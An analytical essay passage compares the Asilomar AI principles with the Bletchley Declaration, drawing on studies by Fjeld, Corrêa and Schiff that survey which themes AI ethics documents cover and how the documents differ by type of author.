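*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) sorted 36 prominent documents, including the Asilomar principles, into eight themes. Six of these are also among the ten subjects that the Bletchley Declaration lists as needing attention: privacy, accountability, safety, transparency, fairness and human control of technology. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) covered 200 documents and found that much the same subjects were the most common.

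The governments at Bletchley therefore wrote the list that almost anyone writing AI principles by then would have written. The Asilomar principles are more unusual. They do not cover bias, which the Bletchley Declaration mentions, and they refer to fairness only in a question about legal systems. They include superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, which few other documents did. FLI had brought together an unusual number of people who thought about these subjects, so the absence of these subjects from a government text needs less explanation than their presence in FLI's.

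This reasoning is weaker for weapons and race avoidance. Both subjects were familiar to governments in 2023, and officials did not need to share FLI's more speculative concerns to see that competing companies might rush. The studies also count subjects and mostly can't measure how much a document requires of anyone. In such a count, "privacy and data protection" in the Bletchley Declaration would be the same as the right to control one's data in principle 12.

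In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) checked 112 documents from 25 countries against a list of 25 ethical topics to see how they differed by type of author. Public bodies and non-governmental organisations covered more topics than companies did, engaged more with law and regulation, and consulted more widely before publishing. On these measures, the main difference was between companies and the other two groups.

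If states generally had quite different aims from independent groups, their documents would probably look less alike than those Schiff and colleagues collected. But that collection ends in mid-2019, when most governments were writing national strategies and ethical guidelines for their own use. They had not yet tried to negotiate a text on the most powerful AI systems with the rivals who were building them.
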